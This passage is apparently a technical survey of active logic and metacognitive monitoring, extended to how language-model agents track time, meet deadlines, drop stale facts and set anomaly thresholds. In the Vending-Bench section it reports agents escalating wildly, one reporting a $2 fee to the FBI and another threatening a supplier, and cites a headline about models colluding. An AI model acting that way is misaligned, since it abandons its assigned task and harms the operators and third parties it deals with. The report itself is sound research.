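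The planner stores an unfinished plan as a belief. The plan lists actions, each with the conditions it needs and the results it should have. Some inference rules fill in missing actions, and others estimate how long the plan will take and check whether enough time remains. Suppose the train will arrive at step 100. At step 10, Dudley has a plan that takes 80 steps, 60 to reach Nell and 20 to untie her. He has 90 steps left, so he can think for ten more. By step 21 only 79 remain, and he has to find a shorter plan.

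Other researchers had tried to calculate in advance how much thinking an agent should do. According to Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, those methods needed a lot of prior knowledge, such as the probabilities of events and the value of different outcomes, and did not count the time the calculation itself took. Nirkhe and colleagues doubted that anyone could predict how long planning would take in a truly unfamiliar situation, so their agent measures the time as it plans. Measuring is more accurate than predicting but less useful for deciding what to do. Dudley can tell when a plan has stopped being feasible, but not whether ten more steps of thought are likely to produce a better one. The planner in Cox and Raja's example does judge whether more thought is likely to help, which requires the kind of estimate that Dudley lacks.

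Nirkhe and colleagues aimed to show that one set of rules could handle planning, acting and the passage of time, not to build a competitive planner. They solved variations of the Nell and Dudley problem in the programming language Prolog, and considered actions in a fixed order to keep the planning simple.

Deadlines also affect how an agent should handle contradictions. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis point out that if Dudley finds one while the train is approaching, he may do best to put it aside. Active logic allows this because an unresolved contradiction does no immediate damage. In terms of the metacognitive loop, the agent has noted the anomaly and can assess it later.

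### What counts as correct reasoning

Logicians usually justify a rule by showing that it is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Contradictory premises can't all be true, so every inference from them passes this test and the test is useless. An agent that expects to contradict itself needs another standard. An earlier variant of active logic had its own formal foundation. *Thinking takes time* (Nirkhe, Kraus and Perlis, 1995) reports that the variant's rules were sound under that foundation and also complete, meaning that they yield every conclusion they should. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues wanted a standard that would fit many different sets of rules and would apply to agents with inconsistent beliefs.

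They started from the observation that contradictory beliefs seem consistent until someone notices the contradiction. Their example is Fred, who believes that John is from the Midwest, that if John is from the Midwest he is unhappy, and that John is happy. Fred has never considered these beliefs together, so for now he reasons as if the "happy" in one had nothing to do with the "unhappy" in another.

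The apperception function, whose name uses an old philosophical word for awareness of one's own mind, expresses this formally. It attaches a number to each occurrence of each basic sentence, and occurrences with different numbers count as different sentences. If H stands for "John is happy", Fred's beliefs might contain both H₀ and ¬H₁ without conflict.

A sentence about the world then follows in one step if some numbering of the agent's beliefs makes them consistent, and if classical logic derives the sentence from the numbered beliefs once any direct contradictions have been removed. Such a numbering always exists, because the agent can give every occurrence its own number. If the beliefs were consistent from the start, the agent can leave the numbers alone and draw the usual classical conclusions. The check for direct contradictions ignores the numbers, so if Fred ever concludes that John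 is unhappy, he will notice the clash with his belief that John is happy.

Sentences about the agent itself, such as Now, Contra and the records of past beliefs, don't need this treatment. Even if Fred's beliefs H and ¬H contradict each other, the sentences "Fred believes H" and "Fred believes ¬H" can both be true.

### Hovold's objection

*On the reasoning of real-world agents*, by Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, gave an earlier version of the semantics with a similar device called a "perception function". According to the 2008 paper, all the numbers returned to zero after each step. This was easy to implement, since an agent could choose a few clearly consistent beliefs, reason with those, and start afresh at the next step. But Hovold's master's thesis at Lund University, *On a Semantics for Active Logic* (2005), showed that the device still let any conclusion follow from a contradiction,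 which it was meant to prevent.

Suppose an agent believes A, "if A then B", and ¬B. These beliefs are inconsistent, but no two of them directly contradict each other. Let C be any sentence.

1. The agent renumbers the A that stands alone, which breaks its link with "if A then B". The beliefs are now consistent. From ¬B the agent infers "if B then C", which classical logic allows because a conditional with a false first half counts as true.
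2. The numbers go back to zero. This time the agent renumbers the B in ¬B. The other beliefs are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", and from these it infers C.

Each step is reasonable on its own, but the agent treats B as false in the first step and as true in the second, which uses the first step's conclusion. Since C could be anything, the agent can prove any sentence in two steps.

Anderson and colleagues responded by no longer resetting the numbers. If the agent has separated two occurrences of A to draw a conclusion, they remain separate, and the second step fails because A no longer connects with "if A then B". However, the published definition does not quite guarantee this, because each new apperception function can replace a number with any other, including the original. The agent could therefore undo its first renumbering and repeat Hovold's derivation. The repair also needs to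 require that occurrences, once separated, can never be joined again.

That condition stops the flood, but the agent also loses useful conclusions. If the agent gives different numbers to the A in "A" and the A in "if A then B", it cannot infer B, even if B is true and important. If every occurrence has its own number, it can infer little beyond tautologies and trivial variations on what it already believes. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that many such agents would soon run out of interesting things to conclude.

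Anderson and colleagues describe an ideal agent that avoids the problem by trying every relevant numbering in parallel, but they accept that nobody could build it for practical use. More realistically, they propose going back to resetting the numbers and leaving out the rule that infers "if B then C" from ¬B, which Hovold's derivation needs in order to begin. The simplest such agent has five rules: the clock, inheritance, modus ponens, the contradiction rule and positive introspection. They consider it adequate for many practical situations but offer no experiment to support this. They leave open which combination of rules would let an agent infer as much as possible without causing another flood.

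In practice, an agent's safety comes more from a short list of weak rules than from the apperception function. Designers can still use the function to judge the list. The function also shows that they can't approve rules one at a time, because two inferences that are each acceptable may not be acceptable together.

### What the theory leaves out

The 2008 semantics covers a single agent in a world that never changes. Its language is essentially propositional, so it can express "John is happy" but not "everyone from the Midwest is unhappy". It also separates sentences about the world from sentences about the agent and its clock, so it cannot express "if it is now 11:40, leave". The semantics does not cover the lunch example, the airport expectation or the deadline planner.

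Anderson and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to reasoning about a changing world, but they note a difficulty with inheritance. If it is raining now, it will probably be raining in five minutes, but an agent shouldn't still believe so tomorrow on the same evidence. It can keep a belief about the position of a mountain much longer. An agent therefore needs to estimate how long each kind of fact remains true, but the basic inheritance rule treats them all alike. This matters for anomaly detection because an agent that keeps a belief too long will find contradictions that show only that time has passed.

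The logic also leaves the choice between contradictory beliefs to the application, according to Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues. They have used a ranking of reliability to choose, but they accept that the agent may sometimes never decide. Suppose it knows that Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, and learns that Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. It has no good reason to prefer either conclusion about whether he was a pacifist, and withholding both may be its best option.

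Memory is a more immediate problem. Under positive introspection, each belief produces a record that the agent held it, and that record produces another at the next step. Inheritance also carries the existing beliefs forward, so the number of beliefs roughly doubles at each step. An agent that applied the five rules literally would go from ten beliefs to more than ten million in twenty steps, or about two seconds. The 1990 version left out positive introspection, and later software moved beliefs older than a set threshold into a log file that the agent could search.

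The group had tried a stricter limit even before it developed step-logic. In Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis's model, the agent reasons only with the beliefs in a small short-term memory and retrieves others by association. They found that eight items was the smallest size that worked across several kinds of task, and that larger sizes had no advantage. A small memory keeps reasoning fast, but the agent notices a contradiction only when both sides are in short-term memory together. A designer therefore has to make sure that an expectation is still there when the observation that might contradict it arrives.

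### Other ways to live with contradictions

Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, record the reasons for every belief. When a contradiction appears, a separate process traces it back to an assumption and withdraws that assumption along with whatever depended on it. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis object that the main reasoner must wait for this process to finish, and that settling a conflict about birds takes the same knowledge of birds as any other reasoning about them. Active logic reasons and resolves contradictions in one process, so the agent can keep acting while it thinks about the conflict. But to trace a contradiction to its source, it still needs much the same record of reasons that Doyle's system keeps.

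Under the leading formal theory of belief revision, an agent accepts new information and gives up whichever old beliefs it must to stay consistent. Active logic doesn't automatically favor new information, so an agent whose sensors may fail can reject an observation that conflicts with well-supported beliefs. The simple repair rule in the airport example, "believe the observation", is therefore only one of many possible policies, and it is a poor one if a broken sensor caused the anomaly.

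Most other paraconsistent logics limit the damage from a contradiction without starting a repair. One approach takes every consistent subset of the beliefs that can't be enlarged without contradiction, and accepts only what follows from all of them. If the beliefs are P, ¬P and Q, these subsets are {P, Q} and {¬P, Q}, so the agent accepts Q and suspends judgement on P, much as it would in active logic. But this method has to check the whole set of beliefs for consistency, while active logic's contradiction rule only compares pairs of sentences. Another approach adds truth values, letting a sentence be true, false, both or neither. Active logic's Contra record instead gives the agent a new belief about its own reasoning, from which it can start an investigation.

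SNePS, a reasoning system developed by Stuart Shapiro and colleagues, is the closest to active logic in how it treats time. It controlled a robot called Cassie that kept track of the present moment and used this to choose the right verb tenses and plan when to recharge its battery. In *Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time*, Haythem Ismail and Shapiro similarly object that some ordinary logics of time could just as well describe positions along a line, because nothing in the reasoning depends on time passing. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues see two main differences between SNePS and active logic. The first is that in SNePS an external mechanism updates the present moment whenever Cassie acts or reasons, while in active logic the inference rules do it. The second is that in SNePS nothing follows from a contradiction, so there is no equivalent of Contra to prompt a repair.

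Brody and Perlis (2022) later took the idea of reasoning in time further. Their *Diasynchronic Logic* sketches a logic in which even a single sentence unfolds over time, so that an agent can monitor and change a thought before it is complete.

The Lund group, where Hovold wrote his thesis, approached active logic through labelled deductive systems, in which every sentence carries a label and the rules work on labels and sentences together. In an example from Malec's *Active Logic and Practice* (2009), the label counts reasoning steps. If A has label 2 and "if A then B" has label 4, then B gets label 5, one more than the larger of the two. A limit on the label limits how far the agent can reason. If the labels stand for moments in time, the result is close to active logic, and the same framework could also track memory or energy.

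Malec's group used this approach to build a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions automatically, and tested it on a story about a service robot with a day of tasks and deadlines. When something goes wrong, the robot has to recognise the problem and make a new plan in time. The prover could do the necessary reasoning in principle, but it was inefficient and probably leaked memory, so the group considered rewriting it for speed. Malec also found that active logic in its original form inevitably makes the number of beliefs explode, and turned to the group's early work on short-term memory for a remedy. He had meant to call the paper "Active Logic in Practice", but decided that the logic needed much more work to justify that title.

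## Time and contradictory information in language-model agents

A language model has none of active logic's rules. An agent built on one can track time or spot a contradiction only if it learned to in training or its harness helps. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well such agents judge elapsed time, act before a deadline while still reasoning, drop outdated facts and handle conflicting information.

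### Knowing how much time has passed

A language model has no internal clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes two states. On standby, the model computes nothing while it waits for input, so it can't distinguish a one-second pause from a one-week pause unless the input contains a clue. When active, it produces tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another, and it could in principle estimate the elapsed time by counting them if it had data on its own speed.

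Models seem to be poor at estimating their own speed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested four model families on 68 tasks and found that the models overestimated their completion times by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. When asked which of two tasks would take longer, GPT-5 was right only 18 per cent of the time if the tasks' complexity labels suggested the wrong answer.

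More recent agents do better when they have access to time cues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how long they had taken over 23 tasks they had just finished. GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by 7 per cent. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the record of its work, it was off by a factor of more than five. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were off by a factor of about 2.6 without the cues. The agents had been working out the time from evidence in their transcripts, which works well as long as that evidence is available.

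Using time well is harder for agents than reading it. In the main experiment, the agents were told to work on each of 222 tasks for a set period. Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs, Sol in 39 per cent and Fable in 4 per cent. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable only twice as long, because Fable mostly stopped when it considered the task done. Keeping to the requested time did not always mean working for all of it, since in 14 of the 158 Astra runs with usable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish the task and then slept.

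All three agents could check a clock, but they had to decide to do so. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a hard exam question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after fifteen. In active logic, by contrast, a clock rule updates the time at every step, whether or not the agent decides to check it.

### Reasoning while a deadline approaches

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Each message used up the time a person would need to speak it. GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 4 per cent of negotiations when they were given only the total time allowed, and in 32 per cent when every message came with the number of seconds left. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was on turns instead of seconds,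 which shows they were able to negotiate.

A vague reminder to act with urgency worked better than the countdown. The agents therefore needed to recognize when to accept an offer, as well as know how much time was left. The deadline planner built on active logic connected the time left to the decision to act through an explicit rule that compared the length of a plan with the time remaining.

Sehgal and colleagues also told agents to estimate the remaining time themselves. This worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1 (36 per cent of deals against 24 in that round of tests) but worse for GPT-4.1 (56 against 70). GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with no help (14 against 16).

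In those negotiations, only the spoken words used up time. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) made thinking take up time too in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games, in which the agent crosses a busy road, steers a snake towards food, or cooks with a partner. Each game moves on each time the agent generates a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has chosen an action.

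Agents received scores from 0 to 1. The score of an agent that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the interval between moves shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. In one game, it steered a snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was still reasoning about its old position. An agent that always answered quickly kept up with the pace, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. AgileThinker combines the two approaches by running a slow planner and a fast model side by side. The fast model reads the latest game state and whatever the planner has written so far, then chooses a move. AgileThinker's score fell only to 0.58 under time pressure and to 0.50 on the hardest games.

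Frontier models have the same difficulty. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested them on 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on a keyboard that keeps rotating. Astra won 9 per cent of the games at normal speed and 75 per cent when the game paused for each decision. More reasoning effort helped a lot in the paused games but hardly at all in the live ones. Active logic would not have solved this, because it counts the time spent thinking but does not make thinking faster.

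When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write code, its success rate at normal speed rose to 31 per cent. In the keyboard game, the model did its slow reasoning in advance, writing an ordinary script that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds.

### Dropping facts that have gone stale

An agent that looked up a share price an hour ago should look it up again before quoting it, but it doesn't need to recheck the radius of the Earth. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this judgement with conversations in 76 settings. They varied how much time passed before the user's last question and asked people whether the agent should answer from what it already had or use a tool to check again. They compared the choices of 18 models with the human answers, keeping only the cases where people were confident.

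Guessing scores 50 per cent on their measure. Without timestamps, the models had no way to know how long the gap was, and the best scored just over 55. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65. Most models used tools more often, whether or not people would have checked again. Stating the length of the gap outright made little difference. The models also checked more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they partly judged how old their information was by the number of messages.

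Basic active logic is no better at this, since its inheritance rule treats all beliefs alike. A language model does learn something about how quickly different things change, because its training text is full of such information, but it is difficult to get the model to use that knowledge. Cheng and colleagues examined the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models and found that fewer than 4 per cent of the passages contained a timestamp.

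### Conflicting information and the vending machine

The airport example from active logic has a close counterpart in Backlund and Petersson (2025), *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent orders stock by email and sends a helper to fill the machine. Suppliers give an expected delivery date, but the goods may arrive later that day, after the agent has started work. Agents often assumed that the goods had arrived as soon as the date came. They sent the helper to restock, and the helper reported that there was nothing to put in the machine.

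The agent then believed the goods were there but observed that they were not. It only had to wait or check again later, but many agents kept the belief and looked for another explanation. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay. Sonnet still finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

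These agents received evidence of a conflict and often reacted to it strongly, but they failed to trace it to the belief that was wrong. They had treated a predicted delivery date as a fact. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues' old proposal to tag each belief as observed or inferred would have marked the difference. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after noticing that the email announcing its delivery was dated later than its failed attempt to restock.

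Backlund and Petersson found little sign that a full memory caused the failures. Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its memory filled up, on average, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its own did. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.

Later models earn much more. The successor benchmark, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a full simulated year. It adds late and failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports final balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a version where agents compete, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, estimates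 that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the single-player version.

Agents that regularly give up in the first few weeks would be unlikely to reach balances like these. But the balances don't show how an agent reacts when a delivery is late, because better prices or harder bargaining would also increase them. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, describes this general problem with final scores and also measures separate parts of the operation.

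### Why a date in the prompt may not help

In active logic, a rule such as "if it is now 11:40, leave" produces its conclusion once the time comes. A timestamp in a language model's prompt is text, and it influences the answer only as far as the model has learned to use such text. Nothing forces the model to compare one date with another. The timestamp also goes out of date as the model reasons, because the harness writes it before the reasoning starts.

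The evidence supports a limited version of this claim. Timestamps helped the models little in Cheng and colleagues' test, but a countdown raised the number of deals eightfold, and Sol could estimate almost exactly how long it had worked when its transcript contained time cues. In the latter two cases, the question or the message drew attention to time. In Cheng and colleagues' test, a user asked an ordinary question and the model had to infer that the age of its information mattered. A general reminder that time had passed had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples of when to check again substantially helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but most others improved little. Sol is also newer than those models, so general progress may explain some of the difference.

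### Adding clocks, records and checkers

A developer can move some of this work out of the model, most simply by adding a timer to the harness that acts on its own, waking the agent at 11:40 or stopping it at a deadline. Such a timer does the job of the lunch rule. But stopping a model halfway through its reasoning can be useless. When Wen and colleagues cut off the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 at a fixed limit, it scored 0.01, while a model that answered without long reasoning scored 0.39. A language model may have no action ready until it finishes reasoning, whereas an active-logic agent has a usable set of beliefs after every step.

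Another option is a separate store of beliefs. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how models answer questions about time, reports that agents contradict themselves from one turn to the next. It proposes a memory of dated events, a component that updates a timeline, and a check of each new answer against the stored constraints. If the store also recorded sources, the vending agent could remember that the supplier expects delivery on Tuesday without later assuming that the goods have arrived.

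The check is harder to build than active logic's contradiction rule, which looks for a sentence and its exact negation. "Your order will arrive on Tuesday" and "item not found" have no words in common. A program can compare them only once they are in the same form. If a language model translates them into that form, it can make the same mistake in the translation.

A symbolic checker avoids much of this by watching only a few well-defined events. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) formally describes an agent as a language model and a tool runner that exchange text, so a program can apply rules about tool calls at a definite point. For example, a rule might forbid restocking until the inventory lists the goods.

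*Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) developed a richer kind of rule for agents written in logic. A rule can specify events that have happened, a condition that should hold during some period, later events that would cancel the check, and a repair. For the vending machine, a rule might say that goods should appear within five days of the agent's order unless the supplier cancels, and that the agent should write to the supplier if they don't. Costantini notes that, unlike the metacognitive loop, these rules monitor only what a designer has chosen. This reduces the computation needed for checking, but the agent can miss problems the designer didn't anticipate.

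| Design | Closest part of active logic | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp on each message | Clock rule | Resembles it: supplies a time, but no conclusion has to follow |
| Timer that wakes or stops the agent | A rule conditioned on the current time | Corresponds |
| Store of dated, sourced beliefs | Records of past beliefs, with tags for their origin | Corresponds, if the entries are accurate |
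| Check of new answers against the store | Contradiction rule | Resembles it: depends on translating text correctly |
| Separate fast and slow models | None: active logic acts and reasons in one process | Resembles it only in letting the agent act while it reasons |
| Symbolic checker on tool calls | Timed rules and the contradiction rule | Corresponds, for the events it covers |

### Whether training makes this unnecessary

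Perhaps a model could learn all of this without the extra parts. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of Frogger and Snake that kept running while it reasoned. They started with slow games and gradually sped them up. They also added each new state of the game to the model's input while it was reasoning, so that it could revise its decision. On tasks left out of training, the agent earned 83 per cent of the reward on average, compared with 18 per cent for AgileThinker.

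That comparison puts AgileThinker at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues had tested it with much larger models and at least 4,000 tokens between moves, while Schneider and colleagues allowed between 50 and 400, so its planner may have had too little time to be useful. The trained agent also needed a special mechanism that adds new states during reasoning. On Snake tasks with 200 tokens between moves, real-time training raised the score from 0.16 to 0.56, and adding new states raised it to 0.94. Adding states gives the model something like the fresh set of beliefs that active logic has at each step. With 100 tokens between moves, it helped little, but the gradual increase in speed raised the score from 0.57 to 0.90.

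Training also helped models handle stale facts. Cheng and colleagues trained several open models of up to 8 billion parameters on human choices from some of their settings, and the models did much better on the rest. Such training is probably a better way to teach a model how long facts last than writing by hand an expiry date for every kind of fact.

The case for longer context is weaker. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Astra scored 96.3 per cent on a test of finding items in texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens. An agent with that ability should rarely fail to find an old delivery email, but the prompt in such a test specifies what to look for. To notice a conflict, the agent has to connect a new observation with an earlier statement that nobody has asked about.

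Faster models will help with deadlines, though perhaps not soon enough for fast-moving tasks. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra completes computer tasks better than Sol and in about half the time. Yet when Aggarwal and Welleck slowed their games to a quarter of normal speed, Astra's success rate rose only from 9 to 17 per cent.

Training cannot give a model on standby a sense of time, because the model isn't computing anything. It can learn to schedule a restart for a particular time, such as 11:40, but the harness has to restart it.

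## Setting expectations and deciding when a deviation counts

A timer that wakes an agent at 11:40 works because someone decided in advance what should happen and when. An agent that monitors itself needs many such decisions. Each expectation has to concern something the agent can check, and needs a threshold for how large a mismatch is worth acting on. An agent that tolerates too little mismatch keeps repairing things that aren't broken, as the sensitive monitor of 2006 did, while one that tolerates too much doesn't act when something is wrong and stays stuck, as in the fence example.

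### What to predict

In the general-purpose version of the metacognitive loop, the host supplies the expectations. In an example from *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011), the action "go to location X" comes with the expectation "be at location X within ten seconds". The host also passes on its sensor readings, such as the time and its position, so that the loop can compare them with the expectations.

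That expectation makes one prediction about the result and another about the time. It helps to keep them apart, because a robot that reaches X after thirty seconds probably has a different problem from one that never gets there. Other expectations concern no particular action:

| What the expectation is about | Example | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Result of an action | After "go to X", the robot is at X | It is somewhere else |
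| Time taken | It arrives within ten seconds | Ten seconds pass and it is still on its way |
| Running performance | Average reward stays near its usual level | The average drops below 85 per cent of that level |
| Continued contact | A command arrives at least once a week | A week passes in silence |

Anderson and colleagues recommend attaching expectations to every action, for single components as well as for the whole agent. Their dialogue system expected a user to answer its question within a time limit, and tried something else if no answer came. Such expectations need a timer, because an agent that checks them only when an observation arrives can't notice that observations have stopped.

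Expectations can come from a designer, a plan or experience. Those written by a designer are precise and work from the first day, but the designer has to know what each action is for. A planner can derive expectations automatically from its description of each action, which lists the results the action should have. For example, after the step "load the package into the truck", the package should be in the truck. Any errors or gaps in the descriptions carry over into the checks.

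An agent that learns from experience, like the grid-world learners, can pick up regularities that nobody thought to write down. But it learns whatever was usual, good or bad. If a camera was out of focus throughout training, the agent will expect blurred images and may treat a repaired camera as an anomaly. A language-model agent can also write down what a command should return before running it. Its guess draws on experience with many other programs, though not necessarily with this one.

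### When there is nothing to contradict

An agent can also meet events it has no expectations about. Meta-AQUA, an earlier program by Cox, reads simple stories and tries to explain why the characters act as they do. When an explanation fails, the program examines a record of its own reasoning to find out why. Cox and colleagues describe three symptoms that can trigger this examination.

A contradiction occurs when an observation differs significantly from what the agent expected. For example, a person greets a new acquaintance as Bill and learns that his name is John. An impasse occurs when the agent tries to form an expectation and can't, as when the person searches his memory for the name and finds nothing. A surprise occurs when the agent had neither formed an expectation nor tried to, as when John then mentions that he is moving to Peru.

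Comparing predictions with observations detects only contradictions. Impasses are also fairly easy to detect because the attempt to predict fails, and the agent can treat that failure as a warning before it acts. A surprise involves neither a mismatch nor a failed attempt to predict, so the agent needs another reason to regard the event as odd.

A statistical picture of normal events can provide an expectation. In *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*, Paisner, Perlis and Cox used a simulated delivery service in which trucks and planes carry packages between cities. At each step, their program counted the packages in trucks, the packages in planes, and so on. It compared the counts in a window of recent steps with those in a window from the start, when everything was normal. After 500 normal plans, the researchers generated 100 plans without the operation that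 unloads planes. The program had no rule about unloading, but it could detect the change because the counts shifted.

This turns a surprise into a contradiction of the expectation that things will go on much as before. However, it delays detection, because the recent window needs enough unusual steps to look different from the old one.

### Watching itself or watching the world

Anderson and colleagues prefer self-monitoring to continuously updating a model of the world. They accept that tracking particular objects can work if a designer knows which ones are likely to change, but in a poorly known environment nobody does. A self-monitoring agent, however, misses improvements in places it has learned to avoid.

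Their grid world shows roughly how large this gap is. Suppose one corner keeps its reward of 10 while the other improves from −10 to 20. The agent starts each trip on one of 62 squares, and only two of them are next to the corner it avoids. From either of those, it has a 1 in 80 chance of entering the corner by accident. If we ignore the few trips on which it wanders over from further away, the agent discovers the improvement on about one trip in 2,500. It makes only about 1,400 trips in 10,000 moves, so it has a better than even chance of never finding out, even though its performance matches its expectations throughout.

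Self-monitoring also depends on the agent measuring its performance correctly. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector for robots, shows examples in which a robot fails to grasp an object but goes on to the placing movement anyway. If this robot judged its performance by the number of steps it had gone through, it would detect no deviation, even though its gripper was empty. A programming agent that counts passing tests has the same problem if the tests don't check what the user wanted. Adjusting the threshold can't help, because the measured number is as high as it should be. The agent needs a separate expectation about the world, such as "the gripper is holding something".

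Even a correct measure may detect a problem too late, as with the agent at the cliff edge. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) tested an agent on a video game about crossing a busy road, where the cars suddenly became invisible. An agent that predicts the next image can notice at once that the cars are missing, while one that monitors only its score learns of the change after it has failed to get across.

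### What a false alarm costs

A detector can raise a false alarm, reporting an anomaly when nothing that matters has changed. It can also miss a change or detect it only after a long delay. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses and delays but usually produces more false alarms, so the designer has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

Anderson and colleagues give a simple condition for this. Monitoring improves performance whenever

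D × V > F × I

D is the number of true detections over some period, and V is the average value of each. F is the number of false alarms, and I is the average loss from the unnecessary intervention each one causes. Suppose a monitor makes 2 detections worth 600 points each and raises 10 false alarms that lose 150 points each. It gains 1,200 points and loses 1,500, so the agent would have done 300 points better without it. Halving the false alarms without missing either detection would give a net gain of 450 points.

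Both V and I compare the agent's actual performance with what it would have been without the intervention. Researchers can measure the difference by running the agent with and without the monitor, as the 2006 experiment did. In ordinary use, the agent either receives the intervention or doesn't, so the designer has to estimate how it would have performed in the other case.

V also depends on how soon the repair takes effect. If a fault loses the agent 10 points per step and would otherwise last 80 steps, an immediate repair saves 800 points, while one that takes effect after 60 steps saves only 200. I depends on the response, since discarding a whole policy sets the agent back more than exploring for a while. In some cases I is close to zero because the agent can't continue anyway. Anderson and colleagues call these barrier perturbations and give the example of a dialogue system that doesn't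 know the main word in a request, where asking what the word means interrupts nothing.

The condition leaves out the cost of running the monitor itself. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose a fuller formula:

(P − F × I + D × V) × Q/R

P is the performance without monitoring, R is the resources the system uses, and Q is the value of a unit of performance relative to a unit of resource. In their example, one system produces 1 unit of performance from 1 unit of resource, and another produces 2 units from 10. The first is five times as efficient. But if performance is worth $1.00 per unit and resources cost $0.10 per unit, they argue that the relative value of the systems is 1 to 2 rather than 5 to 1.

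The formula doesn't give that result. Q is 10 for both systems, so their scores are 10 × 1/1 = 10 and 10 × 2/10 = 2, which is still a ratio of 5 to 1. Multiplying both scores by the same positive number can't reverse their ranking. The ratio of 1 to 2 comes from comparing performance without accounting for resources.

Subtracting costs from benefits avoids the problem. The first system earns $1.00 and spends $0.10, for a net value of $0.90. The second earns $2.00 and spends $1.00, for a net of $1.00. The second is better, as Anderson and colleagues wanted to show, but only slightly, and it would be worse if resources cost more than about 11 cents per unit. This matters when the monitor is itself a large model, because running it at every step could cost more than it saves.

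### Adding up small shortfalls

A single bad result may be chance, while a small decline that persists usually isn't. The cumulative sum, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954, tells them apart by keeping a running total of the shortfalls:

S ← max(0, S + expected − observed − drift)

At each step, the method subtracts the drift, a small allowance for ordinary variation. The total, S, can't go below zero, so a long run of good results doesn't hide a later decline. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

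Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10, with a drift of 1 and a threshold of 5. The rewards vary, and after the fourth observation the world gets slightly worse:

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Shortfall minus drift | −1 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The reward of 6 raises S to 3, but two normal rewards bring it back to zero. The later rewards all stay above 6, but their shortfalls add up, and the alarm goes off at the eighth observation, the fourth since the change. A simpler rule that raised the alarm at any reward below 7 would have reacted to the chance result and missed the real decline.

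The settings determine which mistakes the detector makes. With a threshold of 2, it would raise a false alarm at the second observation. With a drift of 3, S would stay at zero after the change, so the detector would miss it. To also catch improvements, the agent needs a second total that adds up rewards above the expected level. MORPHIN, the grid-world learner whose detector adds up differences from a running average, uses a closely related method.

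Zollicoffer and colleagues object that choosing the threshold and drift requires some idea of how large the changes will be, which an agent facing unforeseen changes doesn't have.

### Taking the threshold from normal runs

The threshold can also be learned from the agent's normal behaviour. Paisner and colleagues did this with a network whose nodes each represent a typical set of readings from their window comparison. When a reading is far from every node, the program adds a node there. The network is trained only on normal data, and the node furthest from "no difference at all" then marks the limit of normal. Later readings that activate a node beyond that limit count as anomalies. On each of three data sets, this did slightly worse than the best hand-picked threshold. But finding that threshold required knowing which data were anomalous, whereas the network needed only normal data.

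Many recent detectors use conformal prediction, which gives a firmer guarantee. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a monitor that gives each moment of a robot's run an anomaly score. The threshold was the highest score from 19 successful runs. If the next successful run is of the same kind, it is equally likely to take any place when all twenty runs are ranked by their highest scores. Its chance of ranking first is one in twenty, so the probability of a false alarm anywhere in the run is at most 5 per cent.

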